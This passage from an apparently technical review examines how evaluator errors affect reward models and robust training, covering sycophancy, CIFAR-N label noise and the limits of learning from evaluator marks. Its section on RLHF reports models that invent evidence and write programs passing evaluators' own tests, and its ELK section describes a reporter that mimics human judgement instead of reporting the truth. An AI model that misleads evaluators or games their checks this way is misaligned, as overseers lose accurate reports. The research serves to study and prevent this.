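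The differences between data sets are also a problem for loss correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the choice of annotators and their instructions influence how much the annotators reward agreement. Error rates measured on one group of evaluators may therefore be wrong for another.

Evidence from people who talk to the model themselves is mixed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers, both in a hypothetical scenario and in live conversation. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and also tested it without such instructions. They first measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs, while a simulated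 user repeatedly pushed back. The objective version scored 81.9%, the uninstructed one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

They then randomly assigned people to one of the four assistants. In one study, 200 participants discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week, and in another, 198 received feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the uninstructed one. However, they did not rate either sycophantic assistant higher than the uninstructed one, and the final emails were about equally good in all four groups.

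A low satisfaction rating may correctly reflect the user's experience, but it becomes a wrong label if developers use it to measure accuracy. If evaluators reward unwarranted agreement, their errors depend on the input and all lean toward agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when such a bias leads a reward model to favour agreement.

### Is the preference for length the evaluator's error?

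Earlier studies found that evaluators tend to choose longer answers. This alone doesn't show that they are wrong, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewritten versions so that the rewriting itself wouldn't affect the result. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

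People leaned slightly against these features, with an average correlation of −0.12 between a feature and their choices, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model. Across the five features, the models' preference contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Lists were an exception, since people mostly shared the reward models' strong preference for them.

The reward models had learned from data in which people chose between naturally occurring answers. In a sample of 2,500 such pairs, people chose the answer with lists 65.5% of the time when only one answer had them, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it. Lists and jargon may appear more often in good answers. If so, the evaluators' labels were right and the reward model made the error by scoring lists and jargon as if they were quality, so a method that looks for wrong labels would not correct it.

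These results weaken the claim that people wrongly favour length, but they don't refute it. The sample was small, and the longer answers were padded versions of shorter ones. Evaluators may still trust a long answer more when they have no time to check it. When they do, their errors depend on the input and lean in the same direction.

### Wrong answers that most evaluators accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how people judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward model's scores. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the text, but it averaged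 about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests.

For the question-answering task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena preferences. For programming, they replaced human judgement with a simple check that the program passed the two easiest tests. The table shows the evaluators' errors in percent. The last two columns cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

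| Training reward | All errors, before | All errors, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their answers more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the order of the table.

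These averages imply that the local error rate exceeds one half for many wrong answers. If evaluators accept 65.1% of wrong answers on average, then at least 30% of those answers must have a chance of acceptance above one half, because no answer's chance can exceed 100%. For 70.2%, the minimum is 40%. This calculation ignores sampling error, which could be considerable with only 250 questions.

The errors are shared misjudgements, not the result of carelessness. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. The error rate still rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting. The trained models invented evidence, made more consistent arguments for wrong answers, and wrote programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The errors depend on the input, have a common direction and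 are probably not independent between evaluators.

The training set-up has drawn serious criticism. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, reports that the code cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward models did not see the stories. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. The critics restored the full text and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering. As the reward rose during training, accuracy no longer fell but rose from 49% to 72%. But they repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation.

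The original researchers replied in a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that popular training software often truncates text, and that hiding the story from the reward model simulates people who have no time to check long sources.

The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading models. It affects the human results much less, because the evaluators did accept most of the wrong answers to the reading questions. It remains unclear how often the evaluators who label training data see answers this persuasive and hard to check.

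### Evaluators under strain

Errors could also depend on the evaluator's condition at the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They call this a rater state shift.

In this model, a fraction f of the labels comes from evaluators in a shifted state, who are more likely to choose the comforting answer by δ. This raises the overall probability of choosing that answer by f × δ. If a fifth of the labels come from such evaluators and δ is 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%. This shift alone would reverse the majority only in nearly tied pairs, but it would recur across all conversations about distress, and collecting more labels would not remove it.

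The judgments of evaluators who work for the same company and see the same material might also shift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 evaluators in groups of 200. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent evaluators. Such shared shifts would break the assumptions that evaluators are independent, that errors don't depend on the input, and that errors have no common direction.

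For now this is only a hypothesis. The paper makes five predictions and describes an audit and a pilot study, but reports no data. One prediction is that evaluators increasingly prefer validating answers the longer they have worked with distressing content. Only the companies hold the records needed to test this. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has measured the correlation between evaluators in preference work. Labels that stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

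### How often are most evaluators wrong?

None of these studies shows how often the local error rate exceeds one half in the preference data that developers use. Measuring this would require a trusted label for each pair and many independent judgements of it. With only five evaluators, each with a 40% chance of being wrong, the majority is still wrong 32% of the time. Counting the pairs with wrong majorities would therefore include many whose error rate is below one half.

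When users made contested moral claims, evaluators favoured the more agreeable answer by 19.6 points in Chatbot Arena, 14.7 in HH-RLHF and 3.3 in Community Alignment. There is no agreed standard for the right response to such claims, so nobody can say how many of these choices were errors.

Evaluators' error rate also depends on which model writes the answers. In Wen and colleagues' first setting, the rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% when the model changed, although the questions and the time limit stayed the same. An error rate measured on one model's answers may therefore underestimate the rate on the next model's answers.

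## How much do robust methods lose when errors depend on the input?

People's errors in judging AI answers depend on what the answers contain, but most tests of robust methods flip labels at random. A few experiments compare the two kinds of error directly. The clearest are in image classification, because researchers there usually know each picture's intended label.

### Do real labels fit the class-conditional model?

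*Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2021) tested statistically whether errors depend only on the true class, as the class-conditional model assumes, and concluded that this is unlikely for real data. The paper's method for input-dependent errors improved accuracy on Clothing1M. Forward correction with a single transition matrix gained less than a point over plain cross-entropy on the same dataset (see section 3).

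*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* gives a more detailed test using CIFAR-N, a dataset made by paying crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training photographs in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The researchers did not use the original labels to reject work, and excluded only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern.

Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 photograph. A single worker was wrong on 17–18% of the photographs, and the majority vote was wrong on 9%. The researchers also made a "worst" set, which uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers gave one, and 40.21% of its labels are wrong. In CIFAR-100, where one worker labelled each photograph, 40.20% of the labels are wrong.

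Workers mostly confused similar classes. In one set of individual labels, they called 13% of trucks automobiles and 11% of cats dogs, but no more than 2% of trucks got any other wrong label. Some of the errors were defensible. When a photograph showed a man holding a flatfish, the official label was usually "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man". In CIFAR-100, workers gave pine trees, shrews and streetcars one particular wrong label more often than the right one. For these classes, the condition that plain training and symmetric losses rely on fails even on average.

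To test whether errors also vary within a class, the researchers sorted the photographs of each class into five groups of similar images, using the features of a network trained on clean labels. They counted how often workers gave each wrong label in each group, then did the same for artificial class-conditional errors with the same average transition matrix. Human errors differed far more between groups than the artificial ones did (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). The ten repetitions of this test reuse the same human labels, so the p-value overstates the certainty, but the conclusion agrees with Chen and colleagues' result.

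### Human errors change the ranking of methods

The researchers trained each method twice, once on the human labels and once on the artificial class-conditional labels with the same transition matrix. The difference in accuracy shows how much each method loses when errors depend on the input. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test photographs in percent. The figures for artificial errors are the accuracy after training on human labels plus the gap that the researchers report.

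| Method | Individual labels, artificial errors | Individual labels, human errors | Worst labels, artificial errors | Worst labels, human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 91.0 | 85.0 | 86.7 | 77.7 |
| Forward correction | 91.7 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 79.8 |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.6 | 90.3 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
| Co-teaching+ | 90.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 83.3 |
| CAL | 91.0 | 90.9 | 85.8 | 85.4 |
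| DivideMix | 95.6 | 95.2 | 92.9 | 92.6 |

Co-teaching+ is a later version of co-teaching, and CAL is a method for errors that depend on the input. Apart from DivideMix, all the methods score within about one point of each other on artificial errors, but their scores span nearly eight points on the worst human labels. CAL has the lowest score on the artificial version of these labels and the second highest on the human version. Results on class-conditional errors therefore give a developer almost no guidance about how a method performs on human errors.

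Forward correction loses seven points on the worst labels, nearly as much as cross-entropy, because its single matrix describes only the average error of each class. DivideMix loses almost nothing, but it also trains two networks on blended images, which helps even when the labels are correct. The linear classifier from section 1, which does not correct for noise, reached 95.71% on the worst labels, though it had the advantage of pretrained features.

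On the worst human labels, ordinary label smoothing reached 82.8% and negative label smoothing 83.0%, both about five points above cross-entropy. This is puzzling because negative smoothing moves the training target in the opposite direction to ordinary smoothing, much as backward correction does, so the two should have opposite effects. Both also gained about two points on clean labels, so at least part of the benefit does not come from undoing label errors.

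The worst labels are harder than any one worker's labels because they can be wrong more than half the time on photographs that each worker usually labels correctly. The overall 40% error rate doesn't show this. If each of three workers independently has a 30% chance of mislabelling a particular photograph, at least one does so with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, and the worst label is wrong whenever any of the three is. In the artificial version, the true class is still the most common label in every class, so the guarantees still hold.

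On CIFAR-100 with human labels, most methods scored within about one point of their result on artificial errors, and several scored slightly higher. So errors that depend on the input don't necessarily lower scores much, and the size of the drop depends on which inputs are mislabeled.

### Where do errors do the most damage?

Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022) studied on which inputs label errors matter most in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. They first calculated a tipping point, the error rate at which the best classifier for the recorded labels stops being right. With c classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, the tipping point is (c − 1)/c, the same limit as for symmetric losses. If the errors from each class go evenly to only s other classes, it falls to s/(s + 1). For example, if every mislabeled truck is labeled "automobile",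 s is 1 and the tipping point is 50%.

When errors depend on the input, there may be no such safe range. Oyen and colleagues trained small neural networks on ten overlapping clouds of points, with 100 training points per cloud. In the most harmful arrangement, points far from any class boundary were the most likely to be mislabeled, and each mislabeled point was given the most plausible wrong class. Accuracy on clean labels dropped markedly with only 10% or 20% of the training labels wrong.

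These errors do so much harm because excess risk weights each wrong prediction by how clear the intended label is. With two classes, predicting the less likely label at an input x adds |2p(x) − 1| to the risk there, where p(x) is the probability that the intended label is "right". When p(x) = 0.55, this adds only 10 percentage points, because even the Bayes classifier errs 45% of the time. When p(x) = 0.99, it adds 98 points. Evaluators therefore do much more harm when they confidently pass clearly wrong answers than when they are unsure about ambiguous ones.

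Oyen and colleagues then tested robust methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows percent accuracy on clean test images when the labels of each class flip to a single similar class. MixUp trains on blends of two images and their labels, and symmetric cross-entropy adds a noise-tolerant term to the usual loss.

| Method | 40% of labels flipped | 60% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 58.9 | 35.3 |
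| CleanLab | 83.4 | 21.7 |
| MixUp | 77.8 | 12.3 |
| Co-teaching | 67.8 | 22.8 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 57.4 | 15.5 |

At 40% label noise, three of the four robust methods beat plain training, by up to 24 points, but at 60% all four do much worse than plain training. The robust methods are better at finding the majority label, which is wrong at 60% noise. Plain training memorises some of the minority labels, which are correct at that noise level.

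This table uses class-conditional errors. Oyen and colleagues repeated the test with errors aimed at particular images, chosen by a program that measures visual similarity. At 40% noise, the results changed by about four points or less, averaged over the three settings of s, and symmetric cross-entropy improved. Errors concentrated in one group of inputs can only mislead a model that can distinguish that group from the rest. One possible reason for the small change is that the program compared shapes rather than meaning, so a network could not easily recognise which images had flipped labels.

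### Clusters of wrong labels

Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, looked for groups that networks do recognise. They trained 1,500 networks on one of CIFAR-N's sets of individual labels, leaving out some of the photographs each time. This let them estimate how often a network predicts a photograph's recorded label when it has trained on that photograph and when it has not. If networks predict the label only after training on the photograph, they have memorised it.

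Networks could reproduce many wrong human labels without memorising them. Even when they had not seen the mislabelled photographs, they gave them the same wrong labels with more than 60% probability, because they had learned the errors from similar photographs. This was rare with artificial class-conditional errors. Lim and colleagues mapped the photographs with these human errors using CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, and found that they formed tight clusters. In one cluster, workers had chosen "horse" where the official label was "deer". The animals looked like moose, so the official label may also be wrong.

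Lim and colleagues created these errors artificially by picking random centres within each class on the map, then changing every label within a set distance of a centre to the nearest other class. Inside each cluster the error rate is 100%, and all the wrong labels name the same class. They compared this with errors placed near the boundaries of a trained network, as in earlier tests. The table shows percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test photographs.

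| Method | 35% wrong, near boundaries | 35% wrong, in clusters | 70% wrong, near boundaries | 70% wrong, in clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.4 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 27.2 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 84.7 | 77.7 | 39.1 | 25.2 |
| Co-teaching+ | 67.1 | 61.0 | 35.4 | 18.3 |
| LRA-Diffusion | 97.1 | 91.7 | 47.2 | 18.6 |
| LRA-Diffusion with soft neighbour labels | 97.3 | 92.8 | 49.2 | 19.1 |

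Every method does worse when the wrong labels are clustered, by 4.5 to 9 points when 35% of the labels are wrong. When 70% are wrong, plain cross-entropy does best on clustered errors, as in Oyen and colleagues' test. On CIFAR-100, with 35% of the labels wrong in clusters, cross-entropy (46.2%) already beats generalised cross-entropy (39.6%) and co-teaching+ (39.1%), although both versions of LRA-Diffusion beat it.

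Networks do not reproduce all the errors in their training labels. If they did, they would mislabel about 35% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs in the first cluster setting, but a network trained with cross-entropy mislabels only 25%. Its features evidently do not match the clusters on the CLIP map exactly.

LRA-Diffusion performs best at the lower error rate. It uses CLIP to find similar photographs and draws on their labels. Lim and colleagues extended it by replacing each label with a mixture of the recorded label and the labels of the 100 nearest photographs. In a small cluster of mislabelled deer, some of those neighbours lie outside the cluster and have the right label. On CIFAR-100 with 35% wrong labels in clusters, this raised accuracy from 50.3% to 58.8%. But the method needs clusters smaller than the neighbourhood. The nearest neighbours of a polished wrong answer would probably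 be other polished wrong answers, and evaluator B from section 1 passes them all.

### Flipped preference labels

Experiments on reward models mostly add artificial errors to existing preference labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) first examined how firmly people hold the preferences they record. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF data. After some comparisons, they had to explain their choice on a page showing only the answer they had preferred. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected.

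Participants objected to only 9% of these 200 swaps. In 21% of cases, they justified the choice with content from the answer they had rejected. In 34.5%, the explanation fitted their original choice, and in the remaining 35.5% it was too vague to match to either answer. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness, and earlier studies found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions.

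The experiment suggests that many choices rest on weak preferences, although the swap was also hard to notice because the page showed only one answer. It does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the participants recorded their choices before the swap. The participants' choices matched the data set's original labels only 56.1% of the time.

Wu then trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion), on about 160,000 HH-RLHF pairs after flipping some labels at random. With 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels flipped, the smaller model's agreement with the annotators on test pairs fell by 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance.

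The reward margin, the average lead that a model gives the preferred answer, shrank much faster, halving at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Random flips shrink the lead even when a model ranks every pair correctly, as section 3's example showed, so a smaller margin is not necessarily the damage that Wu says the usual accuracy test misses. For nearly tied answers, flipping a share ε of the labels multiplies the lead by about 1 − 2ε, so it halves at 25%, between Wu's two values.

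The changed rankings are a better sign of harm. Compared with a model trained on the original labels, the smaller model reversed its preference on 11% of test pairs with 10% of the labels flipped, 20% with 30% flipped and 44% with half flipped. Wu also generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, let each reward model pick the best of a growing number of them, and scored the picks with the model trained on unflipped labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as more labels were flipped and vanished at 50%. Yet every reward model, even the one trained at 50%, gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would see steady improvement. Because a reward model scored the picks, the test measures agreement with that model and not the quality of the answers.

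Flipping labels also made the reward models rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% flipped. With 50% flipped, the labels were pure noise, but the model still tended to rank longer answers higher (the rank correlation between length and reward was 0.39). This tendency cannot come from the labels, so it must come from the pretrained network or the training process. Random errors can leave a model with a systematic bias because they weaken the evidence that would otherwise override it.

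Wu also flipped a chosen 30% of the labels instead of a random 30%. Flipping the pairs with the smallest reward margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, and the smaller one reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins left the signal mostly intact, with 23% reversed. This is the opposite of what Oyen and colleagues found for points far from the boundary. Part of the difference may come from the measures, because Oyen and colleagues counted errors against known labels, whereas Wu compared models with each other and with annotators who often disagree, and nearly tied pairs change order most easily. It is unclear whether errors on close comparisons do more harm in preference data until someone repeats the test on pairs with known right answers.

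Other evidence suggests that random flips do fairly little harm. Wu cites an earlier study in which reward models withstood random flips below 30–40%, and in the SymPO experiments from section 2, DPO lost only about five points of win rate with 40% of the labels flipped.

### Why a shift in ratings can look harmless or harmful

Two studies of ratings seem to contradict each other. *Beyond Binary Preferences* used ratings of answer pairs on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3, where the sign shows which answer the annotator preferred. It corrupted these ratings in two ways, trained reward models on them, and tested the models on RewardBench. The model trained on the original ratings scored 0.843.

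Moving ratings one level up or down, with equal probability, had almost no effect. Scores ranged from 0.808 to 0.846, and the highest came from moving every rating. Replacing ratings with random ones lowered the score more, to 0.757 when half were random and 0.722 when three quarters were.

Both results follow from how often the corrupted ratings favour the wrong answer. Moving a rating by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into the opposite preference. A random rating favours the right and wrong answers three times in seven each, and neither once in seven. Even with three quarters of the ratings replaced by random ones, 57% of the ratings for a pair with a clear preference still favour the right answer, and 32% favour the wrong one.

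Upward and downward one-level moves are equally likely and largely cancel out, so the errors have no common direction, although the researchers call them "systematic". The researchers credit their method, which learns the reward differences between adjacent rating levels, with absorbing these errors. The test shows that the method tolerates small random errors, but it doesn't show how the method handles bias.

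By contrast, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, found that shifted ratings did more harm than random ones. They trained small models to predict a rating from 0 to 10 by combining the scores of ten language-model judges. The "human" ratings came from language models imitating 14 kinds of people, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive. They replaced some of these raters with distorted versions and measured R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain, which was about 0.57 without distortion.

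With random errors of up to 3 points, R² stayed above 0.50 even when 30% of the raters' scores were distorted. Raters who consistently scored up to 2 points too high or too low did more damage, and raters who compressed their scores into the range from 2 to 8 did the most. When half of the raters distorted their scores in these ways, R² fell below 0.40.

Errors can lower R² without changing the order of the answers. Suppose true ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and a model predicts each of them exactly 1 point too high. It ranks every answer correctly, but its R² is only 0.75. Compressing a scale of 0 to 10 evenly into 2 to 8 also keeps the order, though it turns a 9 into 7.4 and a 4 into 4.4. Such shifts matter to a developer who needs accurate scores, for instance to reject answers below a fixed mark. They matter much less for a reward model trained on comparisons, because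 a shift common to both answers cancels out.

A shift that applies only to some answers does change the ranking. If a rater adds 2 points to every polished answer, a polished answer that deserves a 5 ranks above a plain one that deserves a 6. Neither study tested this kind of bias, because the distortions did not depend on the answers' content.

### Testing a directed bias above one half

Among these experiments, the cluster test is closest to evaluator B because it gives most inputs of a recognisable kind the same wrong label, but it uses photographs. Wu's targeted flips also reach a local error rate of 100% on the chosen pairs, but Wu chose them by reward margin, not by a feature such as length or agreement with the user. So there is still no equivalent test on preference data.

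Such a test would need questions with answers that researchers can check. They could pair plainly written correct answers with polished wrong ones, record the wrong answer as preferred in a share f of those pairs, and keep all other labels correct. They could then raise f in small steps to find where each method fails and compare the results with the thresholds calculated for evaluator B in sections 2 and 3, which are 50% for plain training and symmetric losses and about 64% for loss correction with known error rates.

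## Can the evaluator's labels alone show where the evaluator is wrong?

Researchers who plant wrong labels in a test know where those labels are, but a developer who has only an evaluator's marks has to find the errors. Evaluator B's marks alone are not enough to find them, because an evaluator who made no mistakes could have given exactly the same marks.

### Two worlds with the same marks

The learner in section 1 was given two features of each answer, polish and correctness. But the second feature was only a column of yes and no values, not identified as correctness, and the learner had to learn from the marks how much it mattered. Suppose the column records whether an answer agrees with a textbook. If the textbook is always right, B is biased and wrongly passes the 200 polished answers that contradict it. But if the textbook is out of date on the points those 200 answers cover, the answers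 are right and B is perfect.

| Group | Answers | B marks "right" | Truly right if B is biased | Truly right if B is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, agrees with textbook | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Plain, contradicts textbook | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polished, agrees with textbook | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Polished, contradicts textbook | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The answers and the marks are the same in both worlds, so a method that uses nothing else produces the same classifier in both, whether it changes the loss, estimates a transition matrix or drops suspect labels. If this classifier passes the last group, it makes 200 errors if B is biased and none if B is perfect. If it rejects the group, the reverse is true. If it passes each answer in the group with probability t, it makes 200t errors on average if B is biased and 200(1 − t) if B is perfect. These add up to 200, so in at least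 one world the classifier averages 100 errors or more, which is 10% of all answers. More marks from B would not change this.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. At each input, unlimited marks fix a single number, the probability q(x) of a "right" mark. As section 3 showed, this number depends on three others:

q(x) = (1 − e₁(x))p(x) + e₀(x)(1 − p(x)).

Suppose 70% of the marks on some kind of answer are "right". This could be because 70% of the answers are right and the evaluator never errs, because all of them are right and the evaluator rejects 30%, or because all of them are wrong and the evaluator passes 70%. The two error rates can add up to less than 1 in every case, so Menon and colleagues' condition that each mark carries some information does not rule any of them out. The probability that an answer is right therefore cannot be identified from the marks alone. With ten classes,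 the marks fix 9 numbers at each input, but there are 99 unknowns, which are 9 class probabilities and 90 error rates.

### Copying the evaluator

A similar problem arises when an AI system has information that its evaluators lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks good whatever is happening. The model may represent the tampering internally, and its developers would like to train a second network, the reporter, to report it.

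People can write correct training answers only for situations they understand, and two different reporters would fit those answers. One, a direct translator, reports what the predictor represents. The other, a human simulator, reports what a person watching the predicted video would say. Their answers match as long as the video shows what really happened, but differ when someone has tampered with the camera. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

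If B is biased, the problem is worse because the errors are already in the training data. The rule "pass anything correct or polished" is a human simulator of B. It fits B's marks better than the intended rule does, so training favours it.

One proposal is to add a training term that favours the direct translator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. A human simulator should score badly because it uses only what the camera shows. But the page also gives a counterexample, in which a reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the video. Its answers vary as much as the training term requires, but they are not translations of the internal state.

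In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) studied the general problem of inferring what people want from what they do. They treated behaviour as the product of a person's goals and a planning process that turns goals into actions, possibly with mistakes. Many combinations of goals and planning produce the same behaviour. For example, someone who pursues a goal perfectly acts the same way as someone who pursues the opposite goal and fails at every step. They proved that choosing the simplest combination does not solve the problem, because some badly wrong combinations are about as simple as the true one. They concluded that the observer has to add assumptions about what people value or how they err.

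The evaluator from section 1 gives 2 points for correctness and 3 for polish. This person may really value polish at 3 points, or may value only correctness and mistakenly add 3 points for polish. Both explanations predict the same probability for every choice, so the labels alone cannot show which is true.

### How strong is the signal at each input?

The two worlds differ only on some of the inputs. Zhu and colleagues measure how much the recorded labels reveal at each input with what they call relative signal strength. For two classes, it is

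max{ (q(x) − ½) / (p(x) − ½), 0 }.

The numerator is how far the recorded labels lean towards one class, and the denominator is how far the intended labels do. If the recorded and intended labels lean towards opposite classes, the strength is 0. If the evaluator errs at the same rate e(x) on both classes, and e(x) is below one half, the formula in section 1 gives a strength of 1 − 2e(x).

With more classes, write pᵢ for the probability that i is the true class and qᵢ for the probability that i is the recorded one. The strength is the smallest value, over all classes j, of

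(largest q − qⱼ) / (largest p − pⱼ),

where 0/0 counts as infinite. In one of the paper's examples, the second of three classes is certainly correct, and evaluators record the three classes with probabilities 30%, 60% and 10%. The ratio is 0.3 for the first class and 0.5 for the third, so the strength is 0.3. The recorded majority is correct, but its lead over the runner-up is only 30% of the true lead.

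This measure of strength depends on which class gets the most labels, not on how closely the label frequencies match the true probabilities. Suppose the true probabilities of three classes are 5%, 70% and 25%. One evaluator swaps the two less likely classes and labels them with frequencies of 25%, 70% and 5%. Another evaluator's frequencies are 10%, 60% and 30%, which are much closer to the truth overall. Yet the strength is slightly higher for the evaluator who swapped the classes, at 0.69 compared with 0.67.

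Evaluator R, who errs at random on 20% of answers, has a strength of 0.6 everywhere. B has a strength of 1 everywhere if B is perfect, but if B is biased, the strength is 1 on 80% of the answers and 0 on the other 20%. A developer therefore cannot calculate the strength from the marks alone, because it also depends on p(x).

### The error that no method can remove

Let κ be a level of strength, and let ε be the largest share of inputs on which the strength may be κ or less. (In this section and the next two, ε is not an error rate.) Zhu and colleagues prove that no method trained on n recorded labels can guarantee an average excess risk below

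((K − 1)/K)·ε + Ω(1/(κ√n)),

where K is the number of classes. The symbol Ω means "at least some constant times". The second term shrinks to zero as the labels accumulate, but the first does not.

The proof of the first term generalises the two worlds. It puts a share ε of the data on a single input whose recorded label is always class 1, and draws that input's true class at random from all K classes. The recorded label doesn't depend on the draw, so any prediction for that input is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K. On the remaining inputs, the learner has the ordinary problem of learning from limited data, but a small error in predicting the recorded labels can mean an error up to 1/κ times as large in predicting the intended ones.

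Plain training, which Zhu and colleagues call noise-ignorant empirical risk minimisation, comes close to this limit. Its average excess risk is at most

ε + Õ((1/κ)·√(V/n)),

where V measures how rich the family of rules is and Õ means "at most some constant times", ignoring logarithms. The family has to contain the best classifier for the recorded labels.

The reasoning takes only a few steps. If a classifier predicts class j at some input, its excess risk there is (largest q − qⱼ) on the recorded labels and (largest p − pⱼ) on the intended ones. Where the strength exceeds κ, the definition makes the excess risk on the intended labels smaller than 1/κ times the excess risk on the recorded ones. Everywhere else it is at most 1, and these inputs make up at most a share ε. Adding the two parts gives, for any classifier,

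excess risk on intended labels ≤ ε + (1/κ) × excess risk on recorded labels.

Ordinary learning theory then bounds the excess risk on the recorded labels.

For evaluator R, ε is 0 for any κ below 0.6, so the learner can reach the best classifier with enough data. The error from limited data is up to 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as large as with clean labels. For biased evaluator B, ε is 0.2 and K is 2, so the error that remains with unlimited data is between 0.1 and 0.2. The lower figure is the 10% from the two-worlds calculation, and the upper figure is the error plain training produces if B is biased.

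With two classes, the two figures differ because a learner that could identify where the signal was missing could guess at random there and be right half the time. Plain training cannot identify those cases and follows the recorded label. With ten classes the difference nearly disappears, since random guessing is wrong 90% of the time. Robust methods therefore cannot improve much on the worst-case guarantee of plain training, however they change the loss.

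These are worst-case results over every problem with the same ε and κ. A method can do better on particular problems if its assumptions hold. In section 3, loss correction with known class-level error rates did better, rejecting polished wrong answers even though B passed up to 64% of them. Those rates come from checking B's marks against the truth, so a developer can't get them from the marks alone. And if B passes every polished answer, a developer who knows the rates can tell that 200 of the 750 answers marked "right" are wrong, but not which 200.

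Unlike an input with no signal, an input with a weak but positive signal can still be learned with enough labels. In section 2's case, where B passes 45% of the polished wrong answers, the signal strength on those answers is 0.1. The learner eventually gets them right, but it needs roughly 100 times as many labels as it would at a strength of 1, because the second term of the bound depends on κ√n. Zhu and colleagues also prove a version of the upper bound for problems in which weak signals are rare. For those problems, the error that remains with unlimited data is exactly the share of inputs on which the best classifiers for the recorded and intended labels disagree.

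### Ignoring the noise on real labels

Zhu and colleagues used the linear classifier from section 1 to test noise-ignoring training on CIFAR-N. The classifier's features came from DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. The table compares its percentage accuracy on clean test photographs with that of two earlier methods designed to handle the noise.

| Method | CIFAR-10, majority vote | CIFAR-10, one worker's labels | CIFAR-10, worst labels | CIFAR-100 |
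|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 97.7 | 97.4 | 96.3 | 73.8 |
| DivideMix | 95.0 | 95.2 | 92.6 | 71.1 |
| Linear classifier, noise ignored | 98.7 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 83.2 |

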